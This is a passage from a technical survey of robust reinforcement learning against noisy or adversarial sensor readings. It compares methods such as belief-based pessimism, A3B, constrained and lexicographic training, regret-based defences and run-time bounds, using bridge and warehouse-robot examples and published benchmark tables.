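A controller could also be cautious only when its readings are unreliable, as the bridge robot was with its trusted sensor check. Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?*, tried this with a simulated car in CARLA. The car had to drive 150 m along a straight road behind two vehicles that kept braking, and the controller operated only its accelerator and brake.

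The reward favoured speed, especially early in the run, and gave 100 points for finishing. The car lost 50 points if it collided, took more than 7,500 time steps or failed to set off. It observed the road through a small overhead map. To create errors, the experimenters could delete the nearest car ahead, both cars ahead, the car behind, or all three from the map. The errors came at random, so the experiment models unreliable perception rather than a deliberate attacker.

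Grabowsky and colleagues trained three cars with PPO. The standard car always had a correct map. The uninformed car trained with intermittent errors. The informed car trained with the same errors but also received a code that always correctly identified the current error or indicated that there was none. Each car then drove 60 test runs in each condition. The speeds below are average distance divided by average time.

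| | Standard | Uninformed | Informed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct map: metres per 100 steps | 4.4 | 4.1 | 4.9 |
| Correct map: average gap to car ahead | 23 m | 29 m | 24 m |
| Correct map: runs completed | 85% | 70% | 60% |
| Changing errors: metres per 100 steps | 9.6 | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| Changing errors: average gap to car ahead | 23 m | 38 m | 29 m |
| Changing errors: share of steps braking | 22% | 70% | 57% |
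| Changing errors: runs completed | 0% | 58% | 33% |

The standard car was fast under changing errors because it drove straight at vehicles missing from its map. The uninformed car drove defensively throughout. Even with a correct map, it was 7% slower than the standard car and kept a longer gap, although these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The informed car was 20% faster than the uninformed one with a correct map and 33% faster with changing errors.

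The informed car also responded to the type of error. In one run, it closed the gap to between 10 and 15 m when the code indicated that only the car behind was missing from the map. When a vehicle ahead was missing, it slowly dropped back. When all other vehicles were missing, the uninformed car braked 95% of the time, covered only 46 m on average, and usually ran out of time. The informed car covered 80 m, which was still very slow.

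But the informed car completed fewer runs, and timeouts don't explain all the extra failures. Grabowsky and colleagues don't give collision rates, but we can infer limits from their figures. If the published spreads are standard deviations across runs, at most 12% of the informed car's runs with changing errors could have timed out, and at most 6% could have ended because it failed to set off. It failed in 67% of these runs, so it must have collided in about half of them or more. The uninformed car failed in only 42%, counting failures of every kind.

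So the code made the car faster but less safe. The training may be at fault, since a better policy could have ignored the code and driven like the uninformed car. Each column also represents a single selected policy, and another round of training might give a different result. The experiment is good evidence that a policy can learn to vary its caution with the quality of its information, but not that it will do so by the right amount.

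### Pessimism about plausible states

A real controller seldom has a perfect reliability code and has to work out its uncertainty from its own readings. The memory-based controller of Sun and Zheng, described earlier, does this with a set $M_t$ of possible true states. After action $a_t$ and a new reading $\hat{s}_{t+1}$, the set becomes

$$M_{t+1}=\{s' : p(s'|s,a_t)>0\text{ for some }s\in M_t\}\,\cap\,B(\hat{s}_{t+1})$$

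The controller then applies the worst-case rule to this set alone, taking the action $\arg\max_a\min_{s\in M_{t+1}}Q(s,a)$.

Suppose the warehouse robot has narrowed its estimate of its distance from the shelving to between 45 and 60 cm. It moves 5 cm closer, so the distance must now be between 40 and 55 cm. The sensor reads 40 cm and may be wrong by 10 cm, which on its own allows anything from 30 to 50 cm. Only distances from 40 to 50 cm fit both ranges, so the robot no longer has to slow down for shelving at 30 cm, and it loses no protection.

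This exact calculation is impossible in large tasks. When observations are short lists of numbers, Sun and Zheng train a recurrent network that produces a sample of likely true states. When observations are images, they use a diffusion model, which learns to turn noisy pictures into realistic ones. It converts the observed frame into several plausible clean frames, and the controller treats these as the possible states. The table gives the lowest average score across three attacks.

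| | Standard DQN | SA-DQN | Sun and Zheng |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grid, no attack | 157 | 21 | 163 |
| Grid, ε = 0.1 | −11 | −98 | 147 |
| Grid, ε = 0.5 | −53 | −100 | 114 |
| Pong, no attack | 21 | 21 | 20.8 |
| Pong, ε = 15/255 | −21 | −21 | 18.2 |
| Freeway, no attack | 34 | 30 | 31.2 |
| Freeway, ε = 15/255 | 0 | 0 | 28.9 |

The Atari figures are for the faster of two diffusion models. That model loses a little nominal return, 8% on Freeway, but protects against much larger perturbations than SA-DQN can handle. Sun and Zheng acknowledge the loss and suspect that no fixed policy is best against every kind of attack.

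Pessimism may have little to do with the Atari result, since nearly all of the benefit in a separate test on Pong came from cleaning up the image. Under attack, the diffusion model scored 18.8 with an ordinary policy and 19.3 with the worst-case rule, while the worst-case rule alone lost every point. In the grid test described earlier, by contrast, the combination did far better than either part.

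### Beliefs about where an attack came from

Belaire and colleagues instead ask which true states would have given an adversary a reason to produce the observed reading. Their *adversarial counterfactual error* is $V(s_o)-U(b)$, where $V(s_o)$ is the policy's value if the reading $s_o$ is true and nobody attacks. $U(b)$ is its value under attack, given a belief $b$ that assigns probabilities to the possible true states.

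For training, they use an approximation that adds up the error in reward over a run:

$$\delta(s_o)=R(s_o,a)-\sum_{s}b(s)\,R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\delta(s_o')]$$

Here $a=\pi(s_o)$ is the action the policy takes after the reading, and the middle term is the average reward for that action over the states in the belief. The PPO version estimates $\delta$ from recorded runs, multiplies it by a weight $\lambda$, and subtracts the result from the usual estimate of how good each action was. This lowers the estimate for actions that look good only if the reading is correct, but training still rewards nominal return.

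They form the belief in two ways. A2B gives more weight to a candidate state $s$ if the policy would act very differently there than at $s_o$, since that makes the false reading worthwhile for an attacker. A3B also asks whether the attacker had a better option:

$$z(s)=\frac{d(s_o,s)}{d(\nu(s),s)},\qquad b(s)\propto e^{z(s)}$$

where $d(x,s)$ is the KL divergence between the policy's action probabilities at $x$ and at $s$, and $\nu(s)$ is the most disruptive reading that a 50-step search can find from $s$. If the true state was $s$ but another false reading would have changed the policy's action much more, an attacker probably wouldn't have chosen $s_o$, so $s$ gets a low score.

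The score is zero when $s=s_o$, so A3B gives the least weight to the possibility that the reading is correct, which amounts to assuming an attacker is present. But if the search finds the most disruptive reading, no score exceeds 1, so the most suspicious state gets at most $e\approx2.7$ times the weight of the least suspicious. A3B is therefore closer to a weighted average over all nearby states than to a confident estimate of the true one, which may be why it is less conservative than a rule based only on the worst state.

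This table compares A3B with standard PPO. The attacked score is each policy's lowest score across two short-sighted attacks and PA-AD, which Belaire and colleagues trained against each finished policy.

| | PPO, no attack | A3B, no attack | Nominal loss | PPO, attacked | A3B, attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 4,128 | 3,766 | 9% | 128 | 2,580 |
| Walker2d | 5,002 | 5,341 | −7% | 427 | 4,931 |
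| HalfCheetah | 5,794 | 5,538 | 4% | −388 | 4,478 |
| Ant | 5,620 | 5,580 | 1% | −121 | 3,205 |

The nominal losses are small, and the gains under attack are large. Belaire and colleagues also tested the worst-case rule of Everett and colleagues. Without an attack, that rule scored 12.6 in a simulated motorway merge, while A3B and the standard policy both scored 14.9. On Pong, it scored 13 and the other two scored 21. Despite its extra caution, it was also less robust than A3B in both tasks.

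The policies also moved differently in videos. Standard PPO ran fast using only its back leg, WocaR moved more steadily, and A3B used both legs and kept a wide range of motion. The scores still warrant caution because each PA-AD attacker was trained for 500 episodes, a modest search compared with the more than two thousand attackers that Andam and colleagues ran against each method.

### Attacking the estimate of uncertainty

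The main objection to confining robustness to certain states is that an attacker can choose where to strike. If a controller is cautious only when its uncertainty estimate is high, the attacker should try to keep that estimate low, or wait for a state where it is already low. A uniformly cautious policy does not have this weakness.

In the bridge example, suppose an attacker fools the sensor check in a fraction $q$ of the attacked episodes, so that the robot crosses and falls. The average return from checking first is then $9.8-3p-17pq$, where $p$ is the fraction of episodes under attack. If 30% of episodes are under attack, checking has a higher average return than the detour only if the attacker fools the check in less than about 37% of those episodes. If the check can fail at all, the worst-case return falls from 6.8 to −10.2.

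Grabowsky and colleagues' reliability code was always correct, so their results don't show what happens after a false all-clear, when the code wrongly marks the map as reliable. The standard car had learned to trust its map, and when the nearest car ahead was missing from the map, it accelerated to about three times its normal speed and hit that car in every run. An informed car might do the same after a false all-clear.

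Sun and Zheng's exact set of possible states is harder to manipulate. The set always contains the true state as long as the true error stays within the budget and the model of the robot's movement is right. An attacker can still make the robot more cautious than necessary by keeping the set large. The learned networks that replace the exact set lack this guarantee, and Sun and Zheng describe attacks that exploit or manipulate the belief as an open problem.

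A3B uses the belief only during training. The finished policy acts on the current reading alone, so an attacker has no estimate to corrupt while the robot is running. PA-AD's attacks on the finished policies are therefore a fair, if limited, test. A3B's weakness is instead that the belief assumes harmful attacks are those that change the policy's action a lot. At the edge of a bridge, a small change in steering can be fatal, and A3B may give that state too little weight. Belaire and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on this measure of attack strength.

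The defences did badly in the most direct test so far, an attack called SHIFT that uses a diffusion model to generate false images (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*). One of its targets was an image-cleaning defence by Sun and Zheng, who are both in the group that built SHIFT. The group argues that defences like this one had looked strong because attacks limited to small pixel changes can rarely alter what an image means. In a driving simulator, changing pixels by up to 15/255 added visible noise but left every pedestrian in place.

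SHIFT generates images that look realistic and fit the earlier observations. It steers a diffusion model toward images that lead the policy to choose an action with a low value in the true state, and uses a separate network to reject unrealistic images. One version stays close to the real scene and might delete a pedestrian from a crossing. The other shows the car an imagined journey in which it has already passed the crossing. Both lead the car to drive on when it should brake.

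The attacks defeated every defence Sun and colleagues tested and cut returns by more than half in various environments. Remembering past observations is little help against a sequence of false images in which each follows naturally from the last. Like a constant offset in the observations, the error creates no contradiction that the controller could detect. A controller that became less conservative whenever its observations were consistent would therefore do so during such an attack.

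SHIFT isn't limited to the pixel budgets that the defences were built for, and it needs access to the true state, the policy and the defence, so it doesn't refute the results above at their stated budgets. Those results still need to be tested, within the same budgets, against an attacker trained to keep the controller's set of possible states small and to exclude the true state from it. To withstand larger deceptions, a controller would need information that the attacker can't alter, such as readings from a second sensor on a separate channel.

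## Can nominal and worst-case objectives be trained together?

A policy trained only for the worst case will give up any amount of nominal return for the smallest gain under attack. The simplest remedy is to put both returns in one objective:

$$\max_\pi\; w\,V^{\pi}(s)+(1-w)\,\min_\nu V^{\pi\circ\nu}(s)$$

Setting $w=1$ gives standard training, and $w=0$ gives worst-case training. On the bridge with a 0.8 m budget, crossing scores $10w-10(1-w)=20w-10$ and the detour always scores 7, so crossing scores higher when $w$ exceeds 0.85. This is the same break-even point as before if $w$ is the share of episodes without an attack. If a sensor check is available, the robot uses it for any $w$ between about 0.07 and 0.99.

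### Why one weight doesn't suit every task

Most methods add a weighted penalty or an adversarial loss to the ordinary loss, as BARPO does with its guidance term. That weight does not correspond to how often attacks happen. For example, a smoothness penalty measures changes in action, so if the learner uses raw rewards and the designer multiplies them all by ten, the penalty counts for a tenth as much relative to the reward, even though the task is otherwise identical.

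The BARPO results of Li and colleagues show that the same weight can mean very different things on different robots. Of the three values of $\kappa$ they tried on HalfCheetah, 0.3 gave the highest weighted sum of nominal and measured worst-case return for any $w$ between 0.20 and 0.89. On Ant, this held only for $w$ between 0.73 and 0.96. A designer who expects attacks in half of all episodes would therefore do best with 0.3 for HalfCheetah but 1.0 for Ant.

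### Limiting the drop under attack

In September 2026, Andam and colleagues proposed that the designer set a limit on the drop in return and let training find the weight. If $J(\pi)$ is a policy's nominal return and $J(\pi^{wc})$ is its return under the strongest adversary, the problem is

$$\max_\pi J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi)-J(\pi^{wc})\le \eta\,|J(\pi_k)|$$

where $\pi_k$ is the current policy. With $\eta=0.1$, an attack may lower the return by at most 10% of its current nominal value.

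Training can't measure the gap directly, so it uses an upper bound. The version based on RADIAL is

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^{wc})\le -\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A^\pi(s,a)\big]+\alpha^A\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{TV}(\pi\|\pi^{wc})\big]$$

The averages are taken over states the policy visits without an attack, and in the first term the actions come from $\pi^{wc}$. The advantage $A^\pi(s,a)$ is how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state, so the first term is the damage from the actions that false readings cause. It is also RADIAL's training loss. Those actions also take the robot to states it wouldn't normally visit, which the second term accounts for. Its constant is $\alpha^A=2\gamma\max|A^\pi|/(1-\gamma)^2$. In training, a KL divergence replaces $D_{TV}$, because $\mathbb{E}[D_{TV}]\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[D_{KL}]/2}$.

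The second term is the smoothness penalty, which also appears in a similar bound for WocaR. This suggests that adding the penalty should improve RADIAL and WocaR, and it improved both in the experiments. On Walker2d, it raised WocaR's worst-case return from 185 to 4,444 but lowered the nominal return from 6,403 to 4,800. Adding it to RADIAL raised both the nominal and worst-case returns on HalfCheetah and Walker2d.

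To enforce the limit, Andam and colleagues use a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$. Writing $C(\pi)$ for the upper bound and $\Delta$ for the permitted gap, training solves

$$\max_\pi\min_{\lambda\ge0}\;J(\pi)-\lambda\,(C(\pi)-\Delta),\qquad \lambda\leftarrow\max\{0,\;\lambda+\nu\,(C(\pi)-\Delta)\}$$

where $\nu$ is a step size. After each batch of experience, $\lambda$ rises if the bound exceeds the limit and falls otherwise. SA-PPO and the other regularised methods correspond to keeping $\lambda$ fixed throughout.

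RaC-SA ("robustness as a constraint") applies this to the bound containing only the smoothness penalty, and RaC-Radial applies it to the bound above. RaC-Mono requires that the worst-case return never fall from one update to the next. Each table cell gives the nominal return, then the lowest return across the learned attackers.

| | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smoothness penalty, fixed weight | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
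| RaC-SA | 4,983 / 4,802 | 2,276 / 1,074 | 5,763 / 3,866 |
| RADIAL and penalty, fixed weights | 5,272 / 4,614 | 2,877 / 1,054 | 4,588 / 3,977 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 / 3,728 | 2,617 / 1,487 | 5,585 / 4,644 |
| WocaR and penalty, fixed weights | 4,786 / 4,397 | 3,147 / 1,151 | 4,800 / 4,444 |
| RaC-Mono | 5,335 / 4,670 | 2,782 / 1,157 | 4,434 / 1,603 |

Learning the multiplier raised both nominal and worst-case returns in three of the nine comparisons between a RaC method and the row above it, and lowered both in two. The best result is RaC-Radial on Walker2d, which gained 22% in nominal return and 17% in the worst case. On Hopper, RaC-SA lost 36% of the nominal return and was no more robust. The study has no standard PPO policy, so these figures don't show how much nominal return is lost relative to standard training.

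The designer still has to choose $\eta$, and it turned out to be a poor guide to the gap in the finished policy. Andam and colleagues tried 10%, 20% and 50%, and matching scores show which value each policy in the table used:

| | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RaC-SA, permitted drop | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| RaC-SA, measured drop | 4% | 53% | 33% |
| RaC-Radial, permitted drop | 20% | 20% | 10% |
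| RaC-Radial, measured drop | 37% | 43% | 17% |

The comparison is rough because the constraint applies to discounted return during training. But five of the six policies exceeded their limit, probably because the bound is so loose that training can't satisfy it. RaC-SA's bound uses the constant that was 20,000 in the earlier example, where the return is at most 100. In that example, a 20% limit would require an average total variation distance below 0.001. If no useful policy has a distance that small, $\lambda$ keeps rising and the limit has little effect on the result. A stricter limit didn't reliably help. Under one family of attacks on HalfCheetah, RaC-Radial scored 4,680 with a 20% limit and 888 with a 10% limit.

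Even an exact limit on the gap would not limit the nominal loss. If the robot can only cross the bridge or refuse to move, crossing has a gap of 20 and refusing has a gap of zero, so any $\eta$ up to 1 forces it to refuse.

### Limiting the nominal loss

In *Bounded Robustness in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives*, Jarne Ornia, Romao and colleagues (2024) instead limit the loss of nominal return, looking for the most robust policy among those whose nominal return is within a tolerance $\tau$ of the best. They build on the method that Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) present in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, which ranks objectives by priority and improves a lower one only as far as the higher ones allow.

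In the bridge example, a tolerance of 0.2 is enough for the robot to check its sensor, which raises the worst-case return from −10 to 6.8. Without the check, the robot needs a tolerance of 3 to always take the detour, but with a tolerance of 1 it could choose the detour at random on a third of its trips, for a nominal return of 9 and a worst-case return of about −4.3.

There is an important difference from the SA-MDP. Jarne Ornia and colleagues model errors with a *noise kernel* $T(y|x)$, which gives the probability of reading $y$ when the true state is $x$. Under this noise, the policy takes action $u$ with probability

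$$\langle\pi,T\rangle(x,u)=\sum_y T(y|x)\,\pi(y,u)$$

and the loss due to noise is $J(\pi)-J(\langle\pi,T\rangle)$. Nothing in the kernel searches for the reading that would do this particular policy the most harm.

Because the designer may not know the real kernel, training uses an artificial one, $\tilde T$, under which only constant policies keep exactly the same action probabilities. Constant policies, like the coin-flipping one, are immune to any noise. The algorithm repeats four operations:

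1. Take an action, record the reward, and draw an artificial reading $y$ for the current state $x$ from $\tilde T$.
2. Until the nominal return has converged, update the estimate $\hat k$ of the best achievable return.
3. Change the policy to raise its nominal return and to bring its action probabilities at $x$ closer to those at $y$.
4. Raise $\lambda$, which here multiplies the *nominal* objective, if the nominal return is below $\hat k-\tau$, and lower it otherwise.

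The robustness objective on its own would lead to a policy that ignores its observations. The tolerance limits how far training can move toward such a policy.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that training converges to a policy whose nominal return is within $\tau$ of the best. The proof assumes a finite number of states, a base algorithm that converges, and a task in which every policy keeps visiting every state. If the base algorithm only finds a local optimum, the guarantee is relative to that optimum and is weak if that optimum is poor.

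No such guarantee covers the worst-case return. The penalty is an average over visited states and random readings, so one rare reading that sends the robot off the bridge may hardly change the penalty. The $Q$ functions with a small average error had the same weakness.

### Making implausible readings costly

A budget treats every reading inside it as equally available to the adversary and every reading outside it as impossible. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2024), in *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary*, replace the budget with a prior $p(\hat s|s)$ that describes which errors are likely. The adversary can choose any distribution of readings $\nu$ that the prior doesn't rule out, but it pays for departing from the prior:

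$$\min_\nu\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat s\sim\nu}\big[Q(s,\pi(\hat s))\big]+\alpha\,D_{KL}(\nu\,\|\,p)$$

The mixed linear-quadratic controller used a similar charge for large disturbances. Here the best attack has a simple form:

$$\nu(\hat s|s)\;\propto\;p(\hat s|s)\,e^{-Q(s,\pi(\hat s))/\alpha}$$

The adversary multiplies each reading's prior probability by a factor that increases with the harm the reading causes. When $\alpha$ is large, the readings are just ordinary noise, and as $\alpha$ approaches zero, the adversary picks the worst reading the prior allows.

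The bridge shows how $\alpha$ changes the decision. Take the earlier sensor with normally distributed errors, whose standard deviation was 0.3 m. Treating the whole crossing as one decision gives these values, which include the adversary's penalty:

| α | Chance of an offset that causes a fall | Value of crossing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No adversary | 10% | 8.1 |
| 50 | 14% | 7.7 |
| 10 | 44% | 5.2 |
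| 4 | 94% | −0.9 |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | −10 |

The detour is worth 7 throughout, so the robot crosses when $\alpha$ is above about 21. This avoids the needless detour that a budget of 0.6 m caused, but only with a suitable $\alpha$. Since $\alpha$ has the same units as reward, a designer who multiplies all rewards by ten must also multiply $\alpha$ by ten.

Nakanishi and colleagues built two methods on SAC. SofA draws 64 readings from the prior for each state and gives more weight to those that lead to low-value actions. EpsA keeps the conventional box of allowed readings, but uses the worst reading with probability $\kappa$ and a random one otherwise. During training, $\kappa$ rises from 0 to 0.8 or 1.

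To compare SofA and EpsA fairly with the smoothness penalty, the researchers adjusted the penalty's weight until both policies in each comparison had the same nominal return. Few studies do this, and it ensures that a difference under attack doesn't simply reflect a different trade-off between nominal return and robustness. With normally distributed noise, SofA matched or beat the penalty on all four MuJoCo robots against adversaries with $\alpha$ of 4 or more. It did worse than the penalty on Hopper when $\alpha$ was 1 or less, where adversaries are stronger than the $\alpha=4$ adversary it faced at the end of training. Against conventional attacks, EpsA did as well as the penalty or better on HalfCheetah and Ant, and slightly worse on Walker2d, which had the smallest budget.

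HalfCheetah still showed a trade-off. Training SofA with $\alpha=2{,}048$, which is close to plain noise, produced a policy that scored higher without an attack and lower under strong attacks. The researchers recommend their methods except for tasks like this one, where robustness requires conservative behaviour.

### Comparing with what was achievable

Worst-case return judges a policy by its score in the hardest conditions, even if no policy could do well there. *Regret* instead measures how far the policy falls short of the best alternative in the same conditions. Comparing only the three options on the bridge gives:

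| | Regret, sensor correct | Regret, worst offset | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross | 0 | 17 | 17 |
| Take the detour | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Check first | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A robot that minimises its largest regret checks the sensor, without needing to know how often attacks happen. But this result depends on the list of alternatives. If the list includes a robot that steers 0.6 m the other way, cancelling the offset, crossing returns 10 even under attack. The detour then has a regret of 3 in both conditions and the check has a regret of 3.2 under the offset, so the detour is better again.

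Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Worst-case Attacks*, define regret over $T$ episodes, in which the policy $\pi^t$ may change each time and faces the attack $\nu^t$:

$$\text{Regret}(T)=\max_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(J(\pi,\nu^t)-J(\pi^t,\nu^t)\Big)$$

"Beyond Worst-case Attacks: Robust RL with Adaptive Defense via Non-dominated Policies" measures regret, the reward lost relative to the best fixed policy in hindsight. It proves that no algorithm can always keep regret low if the comparison covers every possible policy, even when the adversary has only two readings to choose from in each state. The paper's method, PROTECTED, therefore measures regret against a small set of policies. Training adds a policy to the set if it beats every mixture of the existing ones under some attack. During deployment, the robot picks one policy per episode and gradually favours those that have earned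 more reward.

With five policies, PROTECTED had higher nominal returns than WocaR on all four robots, including 6,319 against 4,156 on Walker2d and 7,095 against 6,032 on HalfCheetah. Its lowest returns across four attacks were also higher. But these scores were measured after the robot had found the best policy for the attack it faced, which took up to 800 episodes. With five policies and 800 episodes, the theory guarantees only that average regret is below about 20% of the largest possible return.

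Belaire and colleagues object that a self-driving car can't adapt after a catastrophe. They tested PROTECTED without adaptation, and its nominal return on HalfCheetah fell from 7,095 to 4,777, which is 18% below standard PPO. Its return under the PA-AD attack fell from 4,411 to 2,331. Much of PROTECTED's benefit evidently came from choosing a policy after seeing the results.

An earlier paper, *Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues, 2023), defines "regret" differently, as a policy's value without an adversary minus the same policy's value with one. A policy that ignores its observations therefore has no regret. In the bridge example, regret is 0 for the detour, 3 for the check and 20 for crossing.

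Minimising this regret alone can therefore be very conservative, and the researchers acknowledge that it can lower nominal returns. For discrete actions, they use a combined objective, $V-\beta\delta$, where $\delta$ approximates the regret and $\beta$ is a "caution weight". If $\delta$ were the exact regret, $V-U$, where $U$ is the value under attack, this would be the weighted sum again, $(1-\beta)V+\beta U$. The approximation adds up differences in *immediate* reward between the reading and the worst nearby state. It can miss a mistake that doesn't reduce reward immediately but leads to a fall later, and one version did poorly in Pong, where rewards are rare.

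On Hopper, the PPO version of this method, RAD-PPO, scored 3,473 without an attack. The 2023 paper compared it with a standard policy that scored 2,741, so robust training seemed to raise the nominal return by 27%. The 2024 paper reports the same score for RAD-PPO, but its standard policy scored 4,128, which makes the difference a 16% loss. RAD-PPO's successor, A3B, averages over nearby states instead of taking the worst one. On HalfCheetah, A3B scored 1,112 points more than RAD-PPO without an attack and 245 more under the PA-AD attack, so being less pessimistic about the true state did not reduce measured robustness there.

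### What the designer has to know

| Approach | What the designer chooses | What could inform the choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted sum | Weight on nominal return | How often attacks happen |
| Constrained training | Largest drop under attack | The worst acceptable performance with false readings |
| Lexicographic training | Largest nominal loss | How much slower the robot may work |
| Softly constrained adversary | Prior over readings, and α | Sensor records for the prior, but nothing direct for α |
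| Regret, as in PROTECTED | Policies or attacks to compare | The conditions the robot is likely to meet |

The permitted nominal loss is the easiest to choose and to check. A warehouse manager can say whether 5% fewer deliveries would be acceptable, then run the robot with an accurate sensor and count its deliveries. But the reward has to reflect what the manager cares about. In the left-turn simulation, a car could drive 15% slower and lose much less than 15% of its return, so a tolerance stated in return could permit a much slower car than intended.

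One can also estimate a prior over readings from measurements, for instance by comparing the robot's position sensor with a motion-capture system over a few weeks. This works for ordinary faults but is little help with a deliberate attacker, who can choose errors that have never appeared in the records. Records are also of limited use for setting the weight. They may show how often a sensor fails, but the frequency of attacks can depend on how vulnerable the robot is.

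The largest permitted drop in return is harder to relate to a deployment's safety requirements, because those are usually absolute, such as never hitting the shelving at full speed, and a percentage of nominal return doesn't express that. The designer also can't confirm that a policy stays within the limit, because the attacks tried so far may have missed the worst one.

A designer who knows both the acceptable slowdown and the sensor's usual errors could set a limit on lost nominal return and choose, among the policies within that limit, the one that does best against a softly constrained adversary. The designer would still have to guess the value of $\alpha$, but a bad guess could not reduce nominal return by more than the limit.

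## Can the level of caution be changed after training?

Designers usually fix the budget or penalty weight before training, but a sensor's errors can change with the weather or with wear. Schott and colleagues also found that a policy trained for one attack strength tends to do worse at others. Some methods leave the trained networks unchanged and adjust the level of caution while the robot is running.

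### Bounds computed at run time

The worst-case rule of Everett and colleagues, which they first presented in 2019, works this way. They train an ordinary Q-network on correct readings, and at each step the controller takes the action with the highest guaranteed lower bound on its value over every state within $\varepsilon$ of the reading. A new $\varepsilon$ takes effect at the next step, and $\varepsilon=0$ restores the standard policy. (They call the method CARRL, a name it happens to share with the driving method of Wei and colleagues.)

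Finding a network's exact lowest value is too slow for real-time control. The difficulty comes from its ReLU units, which output $\max(0,z)$ for an input $z$. The controller first works out the range $[l,u]$ of each unit's input. If the range lies on one side of zero, the unit behaves linearly and needs no approximation. If it straddles zero, the controller replaces the unit with two parallel lines:

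$$\frac{u}{u-l}\,z\;\le\;\max(0,z)\;\le\;\frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l)$$

Each action's value then has a linear lower bound, with a slope $A_{a,i}$ for each input $i$ and a constant $c_a$. For a box of allowed errors, the lowest point of that bound is

$$Q_l(\hat s,a)=c_a+\sum_i A_{a,i}\,\hat s_i-\sum_i \varepsilon_i\,|A_{a,i}|$$

On the collision-avoidance task described earlier, this took 1.85 milliseconds per decision, against 0.30 for the plain network.

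In an invented example, the warehouse robot reads a distance of 40 cm and can drive fast or slowly. Its network has two ReLU units and values the actions at a distance of $d$ centimetres as

$$Q(d,\text{fast})=8+0.2\max(0,d-30)-0.5\max(0,20-d),\qquad Q(d,\text{slow})=7$$

| Assumed error | Lowest value of driving fast | Computed bound | Chosen action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 cm | 8 | 8 | Fast |
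| 15 cm | 8 | 7.2 | Fast |
| 20 cm | 8 | 6.5 | Slow |
| 25 cm | 5.5 | 3.4 | Slow |

Slowing down is the correct worst-case choice at an assumed error of 25 cm, because the shelving could be 15 cm away. The robot also slows down at an assumed error of 20 cm, although driving fast is worth at least 8 at every possible distance. When $d$ is 20, the unit $\max(0,d-30)$ outputs zero, but the line that replaces it gives −7.5, which is multiplied by 0.2 and lowers the bound by 1.5. The robot would start to slow down at an assumed error of 22 cm with exact values, but it does so at about 16 cm with the computed bounds.

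The same calculation also gives upper bounds, which limit how much value the chosen action can give up. At 20 cm, driving fast is worth at most 14 (if the shelving is actually 60 cm away), so driving slowly gives up at most 7. Everett and colleagues call this limit a certificate. It applies only to the network's estimates for one decision, so it doesn't limit the loss of return over a whole episode if those estimates are wrong or the attack continues.

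Loose bounds mattered little in the experiments as long as the assumed error was small. Below an assumed error of 0.1, the fast bounds led to the same action as tighter bounds from a linear program, a slower optimisation method, more than 99% of the time. At larger values, using the fast bounds had much the same effect as slightly increasing $\varepsilon$. The fast bounds did a little better than the tighter ones when $\varepsilon$ was too small for the attack and a little worse when it was too large.

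### Assumed and actual errors

In the collision-avoidance tests, the other agent travelled straight to its goal while an attacker or random noise shifted its apparent position. Raising the assumed error reduced collisions. Reward also rose until the assumed error reached about 0.1, but it dropped sharply above about 0.2. The robot always moved at 1 m/s and could only turn, so it took wider detours when it was more cautious. Everett and colleagues did not measure how long the robot took to reach its goal.

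The results were clearer when the task was balancing a pole on a cart. The standard policy scored the maximum of 200 with correct readings, but 105 when an attacker could shift each reading by 0.075. The controller scored 200 under the same attack when the assumed error was set to 0.1. When the assumed error was much larger, the score fell steeply, whatever the real error was.

Belaire and colleagues later tested the rule on a wider range of tasks. The table gives the lower of the scores under two short-sighted attacks.

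| | Standard, no attack | Worst-case rule, no attack | Nominal loss | Standard, attacked | Worst-case rule, attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Motorway driving | 24.8 | 24.4 | 2% | 13.6 | 4.9 |
| Roundabout | 10.3 | 9.8 | 6% | 3.9 | 5.9 |
| Intersection | 9.3 | 8.0 | 14% | 3.6 | 7.5 |
| Freeway | 29 | 18.5 | 36% | 2 | 15.4 |
| BankHeist | 1,350 | 849 | 37% | 0 | 790 |
| RoadRunner | 42,970 | 26,510 | 38% | 10,003 | 22,100 |

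On the three Atari games, the rule reduced nominal return by more than a third but brought a large gain under attack. On the motorway, it lost almost no nominal return but did worse than the standard policy under attack. The same network can run with any assumed error, so a smaller one might have recovered some of the loss on Atari.

The designer still has to choose $\varepsilon$. Chen and colleagues' method could help by estimating how much error an already trained policy tolerates in each state. If the sensor's actual errors stay within that range in a given state, the standard action is good enough and $\varepsilon$ can be zero there. Everett and colleagues suggest adjusting $\varepsilon$ during operation when the size of the errors is unknown, but they leave open how to do this without losing the guarantees.

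### Choosing among several policies

PROTECTED, Liu and colleagues' method, which picks one policy per episode from a small trained set, needs no estimate of the error. The set includes only *non-dominated* policies, meaning that no other policy or random mixture of policies does at least as well against every attack.

On the bridge with a 0.8 m budget, refusing to move returns 0 with or without an attack, and the detour dominates it. Checking the sensor first returns 9.8 with a correct sensor and 6.8 under the worst offset. No mixture of crossing and taking the detour matches both returns, so checking first is non-dominated.

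To find policies like the check, the training procedure trains a new policy together with an attacker. The attacker is trained to find the conditions in which the new policy beats the best existing one by the most, rather than to minimise the new policy's return. Suppose the set contains only crossing and the detour. If 15% of episodes are under attack, both average 7, while checking averages 9.35. This attack rate gives the check its largest advantage, so the attacker converges on it and the check is added to the set.

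The set's optimality gap is the largest such advantage across all attacks and all possible policies. In this example, the gap is 2.35 before the check is added to the set, if these are the only routes available.

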